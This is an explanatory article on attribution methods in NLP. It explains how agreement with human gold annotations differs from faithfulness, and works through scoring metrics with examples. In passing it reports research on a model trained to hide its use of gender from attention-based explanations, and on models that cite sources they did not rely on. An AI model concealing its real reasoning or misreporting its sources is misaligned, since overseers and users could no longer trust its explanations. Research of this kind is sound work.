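# Faithfulness measured against gold-standard attributions: what it means when an automatic method matches human annotation

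## Attribution, gold annotations and faithfulness

An attribution method identifies the parts of the input on which a particular output of a machine-learning model depended. Researchers in natural language processing use such methods to explain why a classifier labelled a review positive, or to attach citations to answers that a language model draws from documents. To test a method, they often compare the text it selects with text that people marked as evidence for the same answer. These human marks are called gold annotations because researchers treat them as correct.

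Suppose a retrieval-augmented generation system retrieves three passages for the question "In what year did the Eiffel Tower open?" and places them in a language model's prompt. Passage A, from a history of the tower, gives 1889 as its opening year. Passage B, about the 1889 Paris World's Fair, mentions that the tower opened for the fair. Passage C covers the lifts and has no dates. The model answers "1889". An annotator marks passage A as the evidence, and an attribution method picks passage B.

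The method and the annotator can both be correct. The annotator judged that the text of passage A supports the answer, while the method identified passage B as contributing to the model's output of "1889". It is also possible that the model learned the date in training and used none of the passages.

### What an attribution method does

An attribution method takes a model, an input divided into units, and the output to explain. It returns either a score for each unit or a selected set of units, called the evidence. A unit can be a token (a word or word fragment), a sentence or a whole passage. Scores for small units can also be used to choose among larger ones. For example, Ding, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *Attention with Dependency Parsing Augmentation for Fine-Grained Attribution*, add up the token scores in each passage and pick the passage with the highest total.

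Removal-based methods delete part of the input, run the model again and measure how far the probability of the original output falls. Gradient-based methods calculate how strongly that probability responds to small changes in the numerical representation of each input token. Attention-based methods use the model's attention weights, which set how much each earlier token contributes to the processing of the current one. A model can also write its own citations in its answer.

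Removal is the dominant approach for retrieved passages, according to *Cited but Unused* (2026). Its simplest form is leave-one-out, which deletes one unit at a time. Cheng, Geuter and colleagues (2026), in *Jevidence*, apply it to classifiers that choose from a fixed list of answers, and define the score of unit *j* as

*d*ⱼ = *p*(*â* | *x*) − *p*(*â* | *x* without *u*ⱼ)

where *x* is the full input, *u*ⱼ the deleted unit and *â* the answer the model gives when nothing is missing. Say the model gives "1889" a probability of 0.95 with all three passages in place, 0.90 without A, 0.70 without B and 0.95 without C. The scores are then 0.05, 0.25 and 0, and leave-one-out picks B. The method needs an extra run of the model for every unit, which gets expensive on long documents. Cheng and colleagues therefore train a small linear model to predict leave-one-out scores from attention weights, so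 their method belongs partly to both families. In their tests, running leave-one-out itself took 33 to 36 times as long.

*Model Internals-based Answer Attribution for Trustworthy Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Qi, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) uses a gradient-based method. It first identifies the answer tokens whose predicted probabilities shift when the retrieved passages are removed from the prompt. For each of these tokens, it finds the most probable token without the passages, then measures how sensitive the difference between the two tokens' probabilities is to each passage token. If the model would have answered "1887" without the passages, the passage tokens that most affect the choice of "1889" over "1887" get the highest scores. The method attributes nothing to the passages if the model would have answered "1889" just as confidently without them.

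Citations that a model writes itself are generated text, not a measurement of this kind, and they can be wrong in the same way as the rest of the answer. *Did the Model Use That?* (2026) studies models that end an answer with a line beginning "RELIED ON", and counts two errors: leaving out a source that influenced the answer, and listing a source that did not.

Some citation systems search for text that resembles the answer, or use a separate model to check whether a passage supports it, without using the model that produced the answer. Qi and colleagues object that such systems find plausible sources after the fact and don't explain how the answer was produced. Such a source may be enough for a user who only wants to check whether the tower opened in 1889.

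### How people make gold annotations

An annotator normally sees the text and the correct answer, but not the model. Zaidan, Eisner and Piatko (2007), in *Using "Annotator Rationales" to Improve Machine Learning for Text Categorization*, made one of the earliest collections of these annotations. They wanted to train classifiers on fewer examples by also showing them why each example had its label, rather than to check explanations. Their guidelines for film reviews asked annotators to highlight the words and phrases that indicate someone should, or should not, see the film. One of the researchers annotated 1,800 reviews already labelled positive or negative, marking between eight and nine phrases in a typical review, and did not need to know which features the classifier would use.

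The guidelines asked annotators to mark enough phrases to be convincing, but not to go out of their way to find everything. Annotators interpreted this differently. Of four who were compared, the most thorough marked an average of 11.4 phrases per review and the least thorough 5.0. When annotators had to decide on the label themselves, two of them sometimes highlighted the same words to support opposite labels. One marked "Even with its numerous flaws, the movie all comes together" as support for a positive label, while another marked part of it as support for a negative one. So the marks depend on the label an annotator has in mind as well as on the text.

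Gold annotations also depend on the rules of the task. *e-SNLI* (Camburu, Rocktäschel and colleagues, 2018) collected highlights for natural language inference, where a model decides whether one sentence (the premise) entails a second (the hypothesis), contradicts it or leaves it open. Annotators saw both sentences and the correct label, and highlighted the words they considered essential to that label. The pair "An adult dressed in black holds a stick" and "An adult is walking away, empty-handed" was labelled a contradiction, so annotators had to highlight at least one word in each sentence. For pairs labelled neutral, they could highlight words only in the hypothesis. A model can hardly tell that a premise leaves a hypothesis open without using the premise, yet if a method reported premise words for such a pair, none of those words would appear in the gold annotation.

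DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, brought seven datasets with human marks into one format. They use the common name for such marks in text classification, human rationales. Four of the datasets show the main kinds of task:

| Task | Dataset | What the model decides | Average length in tokens |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sentiment | Movie Reviews | whether a review is positive or negative | 774 |
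| Inference | e-SNLI | whether a premise entails a hypothesis, contradicts it or neither | 16 |
| Fact checking | FEVER | whether source texts support or refute a claim | 327 |
| Question answering | MultiRC | whether a proposed answer to a question about a text is true | 303 |

Most of the annotations in the collection cover whole sentences, but those in the film reviews cover phrases and those in e-SNLI cover single words. DeYoung and colleagues point out that human rationales are generally sufficient to justify the answer but don't necessarily include all the evidence for it. For some of the datasets, they paid for a second, exhaustive round of annotation on part of the data.

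Incomplete marking is common in newer benchmarks too. In *One Fact, Many Places*, Yuan, Yao and colleagues (2026) used a language model to search long documents with charts and tables for places that state a required fact but lie outside the gold annotation. They found such a copy for 19.5% of the test questions in one benchmark. In another, which supplies a list of candidate quotations with each question, an unmarked quotation was enough to establish a required fact in 28% of cases. The true rates are probably higher, because two people who rechecked a sample found that the model had missed some copies. Passage B in the Eiffel Tower example is also a copy, since it supports the answer as well as passage A does but the annotator didn't mark it.

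Qi and colleagues used a dataset whose annotators saw an answer written by a model, right or wrong, instead of the correct answer, and judged whether each retrieved document supported it. The annotations therefore concern the model's actual output, but not how the model produced it. The annotators also judged one document at a time, whereas the model had received all of them together. Qi and colleagues had to rerun the model to obtain its internal values, and kept only the 1,144 of 4,720 test examples in which it reproduced the answer the annotators had judged.

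### Faithfulness and plausibility

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) gives the usual definitions. An explanation of a model's output is plausible to the extent that people find it convincing, and faithful to the extent that it accurately reflects the reasoning process that produced the output. An explanation can have either property without the other.

Jacovi and Goldberg illustrate why this matters with a judge who receives a model's prediction of whether a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation. If the explanation cites earlier convictions when the model in fact relied on the defendant's race, the judge takes it for the model's reasoning, finds it sensible and gives the prediction weight. An absurd explanation would at least have made the judge suspicious. Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be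 the worst case.

*Towards Faithful Model Explanation in NLP* (Lyu, Apidianaki and Callison-Burch, 2024) describes how Pruthi and colleagues (2020) trained a model to put very little attention on words such as "he" and "she" while still using gender in its predictions. Anyone who took the attention weights as the explanation would have thought the model had no gender bias.

Lyu and colleagues also describe the two extremes. A printout of all the model's weights would be a perfectly faithful explanation but would convince nobody. At the other extreme, one could ask people which parts of the input matter most when they make the prediction themselves, and present their answers as an explanation of the model. That explanation would be as plausible as possible but unrelated to how the model works. A gold annotation is very close to this second kind of explanation. The model may have relied on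 the same words as the annotator, but nothing in the annotation process ensures that it did.

For this reason, Jacovi and Goldberg argue that tests of faithfulness should not involve human judgement of an explanation's quality. People can't tell whether an explanation is faithful, because if they understood the model that well, they wouldn't need the explanation. Jacovi and Goldberg also rule out tests that depend on the correct answer to the task, since a method should be able to explain a model's errors too.

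The definition is loose because "reasoning process" has no agreed formal meaning for a neural network. Lyu and colleagues observe that researchers tend to define faithfulness by whichever test they run. Jacovi and Goldberg themselves expected no method to be perfectly faithful and asked for faithfulness to be judged by degree. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) attempts a stricter definition, which requires that attribution scores predict the effect of altering the input within a stated tolerance, and that the alterations be of a kind that appeared in training.

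Faithfulness has a different meaning in work on hallucination, where an output is faithful if it stays true to the input, as *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) points out. If all the passages gave 1890 and the model still answered "1889" from memory, the answer would be unfaithful to the passages, but an attribution that credited none of them would be faithful to the model.

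### Two questions about one method

A comparison with gold annotations can answer two different questions. The first is whether the method selects what people selected. This requires only the two selections and a measure of their overlap, and in the example they do not match. The second is whether the method's evidence affects the model's answer as much as the human evidence does. To test this, one has to run the model again, once without passage A and once without passage B, and compare how far the probability of "1889" falls. With the probabilities given earlier, the method's passage has more influence on the answer than the annotator's.

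Researchers can also apply the influence test to human marks alone. *Can human clinical rationales improve the performance and explainability of clinical text classification models?* (2025) assumes that experts' marks are plausible evidence for where a cancer began, but still measures whether they are faithful to the models.

Cheng and colleagues distinguish information that influences a prediction from information relevant to the question, and measure only whether their method finds the relevant information. Their results show how much the two can differ. Leave-one-out measures influence directly, but on 20 of 24 models its top choice matched the human annotation less often than the top choice of the method trained to imitate it. Their method can also find the evidence for the correct answer when the model has given a wrong one. This helps a person check the answer but doesn't show what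 led the model to its error.

Other papers are less careful and call a method "faithful" if it succeeds on either question. Lyu and colleagues report that explanations closer to human perception are often taken to be more faithful when they are only more plausible. Qi and colleagues call their method faithful and report high agreement with human annotation in the same abstract, but their case for faithfulness rests on the method's use of the model's internal values, which the agreement figure doesn't test. DeYoung and colleagues had already warned that agreement does "not establish whether the model actually relied on these particular rationales". Ding and colleagues run both comparisons, but use "faithfulness" only for the one that tests whether the evidence affects the model's output.

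## Scoring agreement with human annotations

The standard agreement scores compare a method's evidence with an annotator's. These scores go back to ERASER, where DeYoung and colleagues proposed one kind for methods that select tokens and another for methods that give every token a number. They did not favour any one score or consider the choice settled. Work on retrieved passages also uses scores from search engine evaluation, such as Hit@k.

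### Scores for selected evidence

Take a text of ten tokens. An annotator marked tokens 3, 4 and 5, and a method selected tokens 4, 5, 6 and 7, so the two share tokens 4 and 5. Precision is the share of the method's tokens that the annotator also marked, here 2/4 = 0.50. Recall is the share of the annotator's tokens that the method found, 2/3 = 0.67. Token F1 is the harmonic mean of precision *P* and recall *R*:

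F1 = 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*) = 4/7 = 0.57

These scores mean little without a random baseline. Three of the ten tokens are gold, so tokens picked at random have an expected precision of 0.30. A random choice of four tokens has an expected F1 of 0.34, and one in three such choices would do at least as well as the method. Selecting the whole text gives a recall of 1 and an F1 of 0.46.

Intersection over union (IoU) divides the number of shared tokens by the number of tokens that either side selected, which gives 2/5 = 0.40. For a single pair of selections, it carries the same information as F1, since IoU = F1 / (2 − F1). DeYoung and colleagues use IoU to give credit for near misses, because one extra token spoils an exact match but usually doesn't change the meaning. They count a predicted span as a match if its IoU with some gold span is above 0.5, and then compute F1 over spans instead of tokens.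 The method's span in the example is below that threshold, so its IoU F1 is 0 although its token F1 is 0.57.

Papers define "IoU F1" differently. *Model Interpretability and Rationale Extraction by Input Mask Optimization* (2025) counts matching spans, as ERASER does. *Being Right for Whose Right Reasons?* (Jakobsen, Cabello and Søgaard, 2023) reports the share of texts in which the IoU between the method's whole selection and the annotator's is at least 0.5. Suppose an annotator marked two phrases of three tokens each, and a method selected all of one phrase and nothing else. Counting spans gives a precision of 1, a recall of 0.5 and an F1 of 0.67. Under the second definition, the text counts as a full match because the IoU is 3/6.

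The choice of score can decide which method looks better. DeYoung and colleagues tested a model that selects words from a film review and classifies the review from those words alone. The version that learned from human marks had an IoU F1 of 0.124 and a token F1 of 0.285, while the version that learned only from the labels had 0.012 and 0.322. The second version would score this way if it selected scattered words, because they can match many gold tokens without covering half of any marked phrase.

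### Scores for ranked evidence

Many attribution methods give every token a score and leave open where to stop. Suppose the method's scores put the ten tokens in the order 4, 6, 5, 7, 3, followed by the other five. The area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC) summarises how precision changes as one moves down the ranking and recall rises. *ReCast* (2026), which looks for the step at which an AI agent's attempt at a task went wrong, computes it as average precision:

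AUPRC = Σⱼ (*R*ⱼ − *R*ⱼ₋₁) *P*ⱼ

where *P*ⱼ and *R*ⱼ are the precision and recall of the top *j* tokens. Recall rises only at gold tokens, which here stand at ranks 1, 3 and 5. The precision at those ranks is 1, 2/3 and 3/5, and the average is 0.76.

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a randomly chosen gold token ranks above a randomly chosen unmarked one. The example has 3 × 7 = 21 such pairs, and the method orders 18 of them correctly, for an AUROC of 0.86. A random ranking scores 0.5 on average, however many tokens are gold. This makes AUROC easy to interpret, but on long texts a method can score high even when its top-ranked tokens are wrong. If three of 1,000 tokens are gold and a method ranks them 11th, 12th and 13th, its AUROC is 0.99, while its AUPRC is 0.16.

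Hit@k and Recall@k depend only on the top *k* units. *DYCP* (2026), which is about choosing which parts of a long conversation to keep in a prompt, defines Hit@k as whether any gold unit is in the top *k*, and Recall@k as the proportion of gold units that are. In the example, the top two tokens are 4 and 6, so Hit@2 is 1 and Recall@2 is 0.33. *PAR²-RAG* (2026) uses "Recall@k" for the measure that others call Hit@k, so its Recall@2 here would be 1. Both measures suit retrieved passages, because a reader may check only the first few. In the Eiffel Tower example, leave-one-out ranks passage B first and passage A, the gold one, second, so Hit@1 is 0 and Hit@2 is 1. But with only three passages, a random ranking would also get a Hit@2 of 1 two times in three.

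| Score | What the method must supply | Value in the ten-token example | Expected value for a random choice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Precision | a selected set | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| Recall | a selected set | 0.67 | 0.40 |
| Token F1 | a selected set | 0.57 | 0.34 |
| IoU | a selected set | 0.40 | 0.23 |
| AUPRC | a full ranking | 0.76 | 0.45 |
| AUROC | a full ranking | 0.86 | 0.50 |
| Hit@2 | the top two units | 1 | 0.53 |
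| Recall@2 | the top two units | 0.33 | 0.20 |

On long texts, the AUPRC of a random ranking is close to the share of tokens that are gold, so it varies widely between datasets. DeYoung and colleagues report this baseline for each of theirs. In their articles on medical trials, where annotators had marked little more than 1% of the text, random scores got an AUPRC of 0.014 and attention weights got 0.506, about 36 times as much. On short commonsense questions, random scores got 0.594, while LIME, a method that fits a simple model to the effects of many small changes to the input, got 0.544. LIME's AUPRC was therefore below chance, even though it was slightly higher than the one for attention. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) also found that explanations made of single tokens often agreed with human annotation less than a random baseline did.

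### Cut-offs, units and the choice of gold

To compute F1 for a method that ranks tokens, researchers have to choose how many of the top tokens to keep. Jakobsen and colleagues keep as many as annotators mark on average, which in their data is about 30% of a text. In the ten-token example, this rule keeps tokens 4, 5 and 6. Token F1 rises from 0.57 to 0.67 and IoU from 0.40 to 0.50, even though the method gives each token the same score as before. An IoU of 0.50 meets a threshold of "at least 0.5" but not one of "above 0.5".

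Scoring larger units changes the result again. Suppose tokens 1 to 5 form one sentence and tokens 6 to 10 another. If a sentence counts as selected whenever it contains a selected token, the annotator chose the first sentence and the method chose both, so F1 is 0.67. If at least half of a sentence's tokens must be selected, the method chose neither sentence and F1 is 0. If the two sentences are scored as one passage, the method and the annotator agree perfectly. For this reason, Xu, Santosh and colleagues (2023), in *From Dissonance to Insights*, warn that earlier work on court cases, which scored whole paragraphs, may have overestimated how well models agree with lawyers.

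Recent papers also differ in what they treat as gold. *RoPE-LIME* (2026) scores sentences against the supporting facts that annotators marked in HotpotQA, a question-answering dataset. *Attention Consistency for LLMs Explanation* (2025) scores tokens and treats those of the answer itself as gold. If the answer is "1889", a method gets full marks for highlighting it in a passage about the Eiffel Tower and none for highlighting "opened".

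Low precision can also result when annotators mark only some of the evidence. In ERASER's validation set of film reviews, annotators marked 7.5% of the text. In 50 reviews that they marked exhaustively, the share was 19.1%. A method that found everything an exhaustive annotator would find could therefore have a precision of about 0.39 against the sparser marks. DeYoung and colleagues similarly note that recall shows whether a method found all the evidence only if the gold annotation is complete.

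### What one annotator scores against another

An F1 of 0.57 may be a good result if a second annotator would score no better. *Disagreeing Rationales* (Muscato, Chen et al., 2026) gives an example from HateXplain, a dataset of English social media posts. Three annotators marked six, eight and five words in an abusive post about immigration. Compared in pairs, their marks have F1 scores of 0.71, 0.91 and 0.62, an average of 0.75. Compared with the majority vote, which keeps the words that at least two of them marked, their marks average 0.87. The second average is higher because each annotator's own marks help decide the majority.

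Published figures for human agreement are often biased upward because they compare each annotator with a majority vote that includes that annotator. DeYoung and colleagues report average F1 scores from 0.62, for yes-or-no questions about Wikipedia passages, to 0.87, for fact checking. They used this kind of comparison for three of the six datasets with a figure. For one of these, the film reviews, two annotators reached an F1 of 0.80. A majority of two requires both annotators, so nearly every word in the merged set was also in each annotator's own marks. This almost guaranteed high recall, which was 0.99, while precision was 0.69. For the fact-checking data and two other datasets, members of the team marked a sample afresh and compared it with the existing annotations, which is a fairer test, although the fact-checking sample had only 24 documents.

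Differences in thoroughness alone can keep the human score well below 1. In the early film-review collection by Zaidan, Eisner and Piatko, the most thorough annotator marked more than twice as many phrases as the least thorough. Even if every phrase on the shorter list were also on the longer one, the F1 between them would be only about 0.61.

Agreement between annotators also depends on the task. *Learning to Explain* (2026) reports Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance. It was 0.84 for sentiment, where words such as "excellent" stand out, 0.64 for judging whether a sentence is grammatical, and 0.46 for hate speech. In the first two tasks, however, annotators checked marks proposed by a language model, which probably raised their agreement. On HateXplain, Muscato and colleagues found an average IoU of 0.35 between annotators, so a typical annotator would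 not count as matching another at the usual threshold of 0.5.

A method can exceed the human-to-human score by choosing the words that most people would mark, since a majority vote cancels out individual habits. To compare a method with a human annotator fairly, researchers can set one annotator aside, merge the others' marks, and score both the method and the held-out annotator against the result. If the two scores are equal, the method agrees with the gold annotation as well as another person would, which is about the most that "matches human annotation" can mean.

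### Disagreement between experts and between groups

Specialists don't necessarily agree with each other more than crowdworkers do. Xu and colleagues asked two experts in international human rights law to read the facts of 40 cases from the European Court of Human Rights. The experts predicted whether the court would find a violation of each article of the European Convention on Human Rights that the applicant had invoked, and marked the words that supported each prediction. This produced 76 case-article pairs. The cases averaged 2,764 words, and one expert marked an average of 485 words per pair while the other marked 373.

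Xu and colleagues measured agreement on each pair with Cohen's kappa, which allows for chance:

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

Here *p*ₒ is the share of words that two people both marked or both left unmarked, and *p*ₑ is the share expected if each had marked as many words as they actually did, but at random. Treating the method in the ten-token example as a second annotator gives a *p*ₒ of 0.70, a *p*ₑ of 0.54 and a κ of 0.35. The two lawyers' κ averaged 0.24 and ranged from −0.03, slightly worse than chance, to 0.56.

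The researchers sorted possible sources of disagreement into two groups. The material could have ambiguous law, unclear narration or missing information about the claim, and the annotators could be careless, differ in outlook or change their views over time. The researchers tested some of these sources statistically and found that missing information mattered most. The experts agreed less on claims under Article 6, the right to a fair trial, because it has many parts and the task did not specify which one was at issue. They also agreed less on claims that the court's database had left out, which were usually secondary ones. Mean kappa was 0.09 for one of these two types of claim and 0.15 for the other, compared with 0.26 to 0.28 for the remaining pairs. Agreement also fell as the number of paragraphs rose.

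Another result is harder to interpret. Xu and colleagues say that the experts agreed more on the text when they predicted different outcomes, perhaps because they drew opposite conclusions from the same facts. But the paper describes coding matching predictions as 1, and with that coding, its figures show more agreement when the predictions matched.

Xu and colleagues used a gradient-based method to explain six classifiers, and compared the words it selected with those each expert marked. The best kappa was 0.12 with one expert and 0.10 with the other. These scores show almost no agreement on a scale where 1 is perfect, but they are between 40% and 50% of the 0.24 kappa between the two experts.

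Jakobsen and colleagues asked whether agreement depends on who the annotators are. They analysed annotations from 744 people in six groups, defined by two age bands and three ethnicities (Black or African American, Latino or Hispanic, and White). Participants labelled items from two sentiment datasets and one dataset of commonsense questions, and marked the words that supported each label. Because different labels call for different evidence, the researchers compared marks only on items where all six groups had chosen the same label. These were 209 of 480 items in one sentiment dataset, 152 of 263 in the other, and 161 of 500 commonsense questions.

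Differences remained even on these items. White annotators' marks were on average the most similar to those of other groups, and young Black annotators' marks were the least similar, especially on sentiment. This could partly be because young Black annotators marked fewer words in one sentiment dataset, 25% compared with 28% to 33% for the other groups. But they marked about as much as everyone else in the other dataset, so that can't be the whole explanation. Each group supplied only one person's marks per item, so some of the difference on any one item reflects the individual annotators rather than their groups.

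The same study compared the groups' annotations with explanations of 16 language models. On sentiment, the explanations mostly agreed better with older annotators than with younger ones of the same ethnicity. With one attribution method, average token F1 was 0.29, and the average gap between the best-matched and worst-matched groups was 0.054. That gap is large enough to reverse the order of two methods with similar scores if two teams recruit annotators from different groups.

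### The same label for different reasons

Annotators who mark the same words may disagree about why those words matter. *LiTEx* (2025) describes an e-SNLI sentence pair in which two annotators highlighted "sweatshirt" and "tank top". One explained that people don't usually wear the two together, and the other that nobody wears a tank top in Alaska. The researchers sorted such explanations into eight types of reasoning, such as word meaning, information missing from the premise, and knowledge of the world. Of 1,002 items with at least three explanations each, 61.2% had explanations of more than one type, although all the explanations for an item supported the same label. People also sometimes highlight different words for essentially the same reason.

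Hong, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Agree, Disagree, Explain*, applied the same types to two datasets, VariErr and LiveNLI, in which annotators chose their own labels. On items where all four annotators agreed on the label, 76% of pairs of annotators in VariErr and 62% in LiveNLI also gave the same type of reason.

Even a single annotator can keep the same label but change the reason for it. For *In the Eye of the Beholder*, Riedler, Orth and colleagues (2026) had five annotators judge a statement first against a caption and later against the photograph it described. The researchers examined 850 pairs of judgements from items on which the pattern of disagreement had changed between the two versions. The annotator kept both the label and the reason in 234 pairs, and kept the label but gave a different reason in another 157. A photograph shows things that a caption leaves out, so these changes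 of reason aren't inconsistency.

Token F1 can't detect any of these differences because it measures only the overlap between the words two people choose, regardless of whether they choose them for the same reason.

### Merging several annotators into one gold set

Benchmarks usually merge the marks of several annotators by majority vote. In the post about immigration, two annotators chose the label "hate speech" and one chose "offensive". Only the annotator who chose "offensive" marked the words "culture", "refugees" and "idiot", so a majority vote drops those words. The merged set no longer shows this disagreement. It also doesn't distinguish words that two annotators marked from words that all three marked.

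Muscato and colleagues trained one version of a model on majority marks and another on graded marks, which weight each word by the share of annotators who marked it. For this post, the first version selected exactly the six majority words, and the second selected all nine words that anyone had marked. The first version has an F1 of 1 against the majority vote, and the second has 0.80. If the gold set is instead all nine words, the scores are reversed.

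Graded marks preserve more of the disagreement, but they require several annotators per text, which most datasets lack. Muscato and colleagues found that graded marks often improved scores, but on a Portuguese dataset whose two annotators agreed more closely, the version trained on majority marks had the highest token F1, at 0.745. Another option is to train a model to predict each annotator's label and explanation separately, as Sarumi, Welch and Braun (2026) do in *Fine-Grained Perspectives*.

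### Error and legitimate variation

Some disagreement between annotators may be error, which a majority vote could be a sensible way to remove. Muscato and colleagues, who argue for preserving disagreement, accept that some of it comes from mistakes, unreliable annotators or a badly designed task. If most of it did, cleaner data would raise the human-to-human score, and only matching the old score would be less of an achievement for an automatic method.

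The evidence suggests that much of the disagreement isn't random. *Human Label Variation as Stable Signal* (2026) found pairwise kappas of only 0.31 to 0.41 for the labels in VariErr, and found that annotators used the labels in different proportions. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) traced the label disagreement in its case study mainly to stable tendencies of individual annotators. Both results concern labels, but they make it less likely that differences between marks are just noise. A stable tendency can still be a bad one, such as always stopping after the first paragraph of a text.

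VariErr was designed to separate annotation errors from legitimate disagreement. According to Sarumi and colleagues, four annotators first gave labels with a one-sentence explanation for each. They then judged whether every explanation, including their own, plausibly supported its label. A label is probably an error if nobody accepts its explanation, and a legitimate alternative if others do. This procedure is more informative than a vote, but it isn't neutral, because annotators also differ in how strictly they judge each other, as *From Ground Truth to Measurement* found.

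Annotation data can't always show whether a disagreement comes from error or from a different reading. In *The Structure of Disagreement in Emotion Annotation* (2026), one annotator had marked too little for the researchers to tell an unusual reading of the texts from poor work. The paper argues that error and variation have to be separated in the individual annotations, before merging. In the legal study, experts disagreed most when the task left out information they needed. This disagreement came from the task rather than from carelessness or differences of opinion, and better instructions might have reduced it. A majority vote can't separate these causes, because it discards careless marks and reasonable minority readings alike.

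## Scoring faithfulness as a gap between a method and gold evidence

The other comparison with gold annotations is the influence test, in which researchers delete each selection in turn and rerun the model to see how the answer changes. Two selections that share no words can have nearly the same effect on the answer.

### The removal drop

A language model writes an answer one token at a time and gives each token a probability based on the text before it. The probability of a whole answer is the product of these probabilities, so its logarithm is their sum. For an input *x* and an answer *y* with tokens *y*₁, *y*₂ and so on,

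log *p*(*y* | *x*) = Σᵢ log *p*(*y*ᵢ | *x*, *y*₁ … *y*ᵢ₋₁)

The next step is to delete the evidence *e* and calculate the log probability of the same answer again. The model doesn't write a new answer here, but only assigns probabilities to the old one. The difference is the removal drop:

drop(*e*) = log *p*(*y* | *x*) − log *p*(*y* | *x* without *e*)

With natural logarithms, a drop of 0.69 means the answer has become half as probable, and a drop of 4.0 means about 55 times less probable. A negative drop means the deletion made the answer more probable, which can happen if the deleted passage supported a different answer. In the Eiffel Tower example, the drops are 0.05 for passage A and 0.31 for passage B.

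*ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) defined this test for text in a language model's prompt. The test also works for one sentence or phrase of a long answer. The answer up to that point stays fixed, and only the tokens in the chosen part count.

Drops from different papers aren't always on the same scale. Cohen-Wang and colleagues add up the log probabilities of all the tokens, while *Context Attribution with Multi-Armed Bandit Optimization* (2025) uses their average. For a 20-token answer, a total drop of 4.0 is an average drop of 0.2. The 2025 paper also has the model write a new answer without the evidence and scores how similar its meaning is to that of the original.

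Researchers also remove evidence in different ways. Cohen-Wang and colleagues delete the tokens, and mention a placeholder as an alternative. Yuan and colleagues, who work with images of pages, cover the evidence with a grey box. In *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Sarpong and Commey (2026) point out that every attribution method of the kind they survey depends on choices like this. A method can replace a missing feature with a fixed value, with values from other inputs, or with values that are likely given the rest of the input. The last two lead to the same scores only if the features are independent. The words of a sentence are not independent, so two teams that remove the same evidence in different ways can get different drops.

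### The gap to gold

The gap to gold compares the drop for the human evidence with the drop for the method's evidence:

gap = drop(gold) − drop(method)

A gap of zero is a tie, and a negative gap means the method's evidence affected the answer more than the annotator's did. In the Eiffel Tower example, the gap is 0.05 − 0.31, or about −0.25.

Questions that take two steps to answer show how far this score can differ from agreement. Suppose the question is "In what year was the architect of the Chrysler Building born?" Passage A is a short biography of William Van Alen that gives the year as 1883 but doesn't mention the building. Passage B names Van Alen as the building's architect, and passage C describes its spire. The annotation rules allow one passage per answer, and the annotator marks A because it contains the year. The model answers "1883", with these illustrative probabilities:

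| Deleted passage | Log probability of "1883" | Probability | Removal drop | Gap to gold |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | −0.1 | 0.90 | – | – |
| A (gold) | −4.1 | 0.017 | 4.0 | 0 |
| B | −3.9 | 0.020 | 3.8 | 0.2 |
| C | −0.3 | 0.74 | 0.2 | 3.8 |

A method that picks passage B has an agreement score of zero, but its gap to gold is only 0.2. Only passage A contains the date, and only passage B connects Van Alen to the building. The answer depends on both passages about equally, but the annotation rules allowed only one to be gold.

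Whether 0.2 is a small gap depends on how well one could do by chance. A random choice among the three passages has an expected drop of (4.0 + 3.8 + 0.2) / 3 = 2.67. One can then calculate how much of the distance from random choice to gold the method recovers:

share recovered = (drop(method) − drop(random)) / (drop(gold) − drop(random))

For passage B this is (3.8 − 2.67) / (4.0 − 2.67), or about 85%. Without correcting for chance, the method would seem to have 95% of the gold passage's effect, but random choice would already have 67%.

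Unlike the plain gap, the share is meaningless when gold evidence does no better than chance. In the Eiffel Tower example, the expected drop is 0.12 for a random passage and the drop is 0.05 for the gold passage, so the formula gives the method a share of about −280% even though the method found the most influential passage.

Averages can hide large differences between questions. If a test set contained only the Eiffel Tower and Chrysler Building questions, the gaps of −0.25 and 0.2 would average about −0.03, almost a tie, even though the method chose a different passage from the annotator both times.

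The method's evidence must also be about as long as the gold evidence. Removing all three passages would leave the model with only the question, so a method that selected them all would probably score higher than one that selected any single passage.

### Comprehensiveness and sufficiency

For classifiers, researchers more often use a pair of scores from ERASER. DeYoung and colleagues define them with plain probabilities instead of logarithms, where *â* is the label that the model predicts from the full input:

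comprehensiveness = *p*(*â* | *x*) − *p*(*â* | *x* without *e*)

sufficiency = *p*(*â* | *x*) − *p*(*â* | *e* alone)

Comprehensiveness is the removal drop without the logarithm. Sufficiency uses the opposite test, keeping the evidence and deleting everything else. *Learning from Sufficient Rationales* (2025) credits sufficiency to Lei and colleagues (2016) and comprehensiveness to Yu and colleagues (2019). The idea of comparing a text with a copy that lacks the marked phrases is older and comes from the film-review study by Zaidan, Eisner and Piatko.

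Under these definitions, good evidence has high comprehensiveness and low sufficiency, because the model should lose confidence when the evidence is removed and keep it when only the evidence remains. Sufficiency can even be negative, if the model is more confident with the evidence alone than with the whole text. In other papers, high sufficiency is good. In *Can human clinical rationales improve the performance and explainability*, for example, a faithful rationale should have both high sufficiency and high comprehensiveness. Subtracting ERASER's sufficiency from 1 gives a number of this kind. A sufficiency of 0.05 is therefore excellent in ERASER but would be poor in the clinical study. The clinical study's scores also come from models trained separately on full reports, on the marked text and on the remaining text, whereas DeYoung and colleagues change the input to a single trained model.

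In the Chrysler Building example, passage A has a comprehensiveness of 0.888, and passage B has 0.885. Suppose the model gives "1883" a probability of only 0.02 when it has A alone. The sufficiency of A is then 0.90 − 0.02 = 0.88, which is very poor. Passages A and B together have a sufficiency of 0.90 − 0.74 = 0.16. The gold passage A scores very well on comprehensiveness but badly on sufficiency because the question needs both passages.

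The choice between probabilities and logarithms can affect which method scores best. If deletion reduces a probability from 0.9 to 0.01, comprehensiveness is 0.89 and the removal drop is 4.5. If it reduces the probability to one in a million, comprehensiveness rises only to 0.90, but the removal drop rises to 13.7. A few answers like the second can dominate the average drop while barely changing average comprehensiveness.

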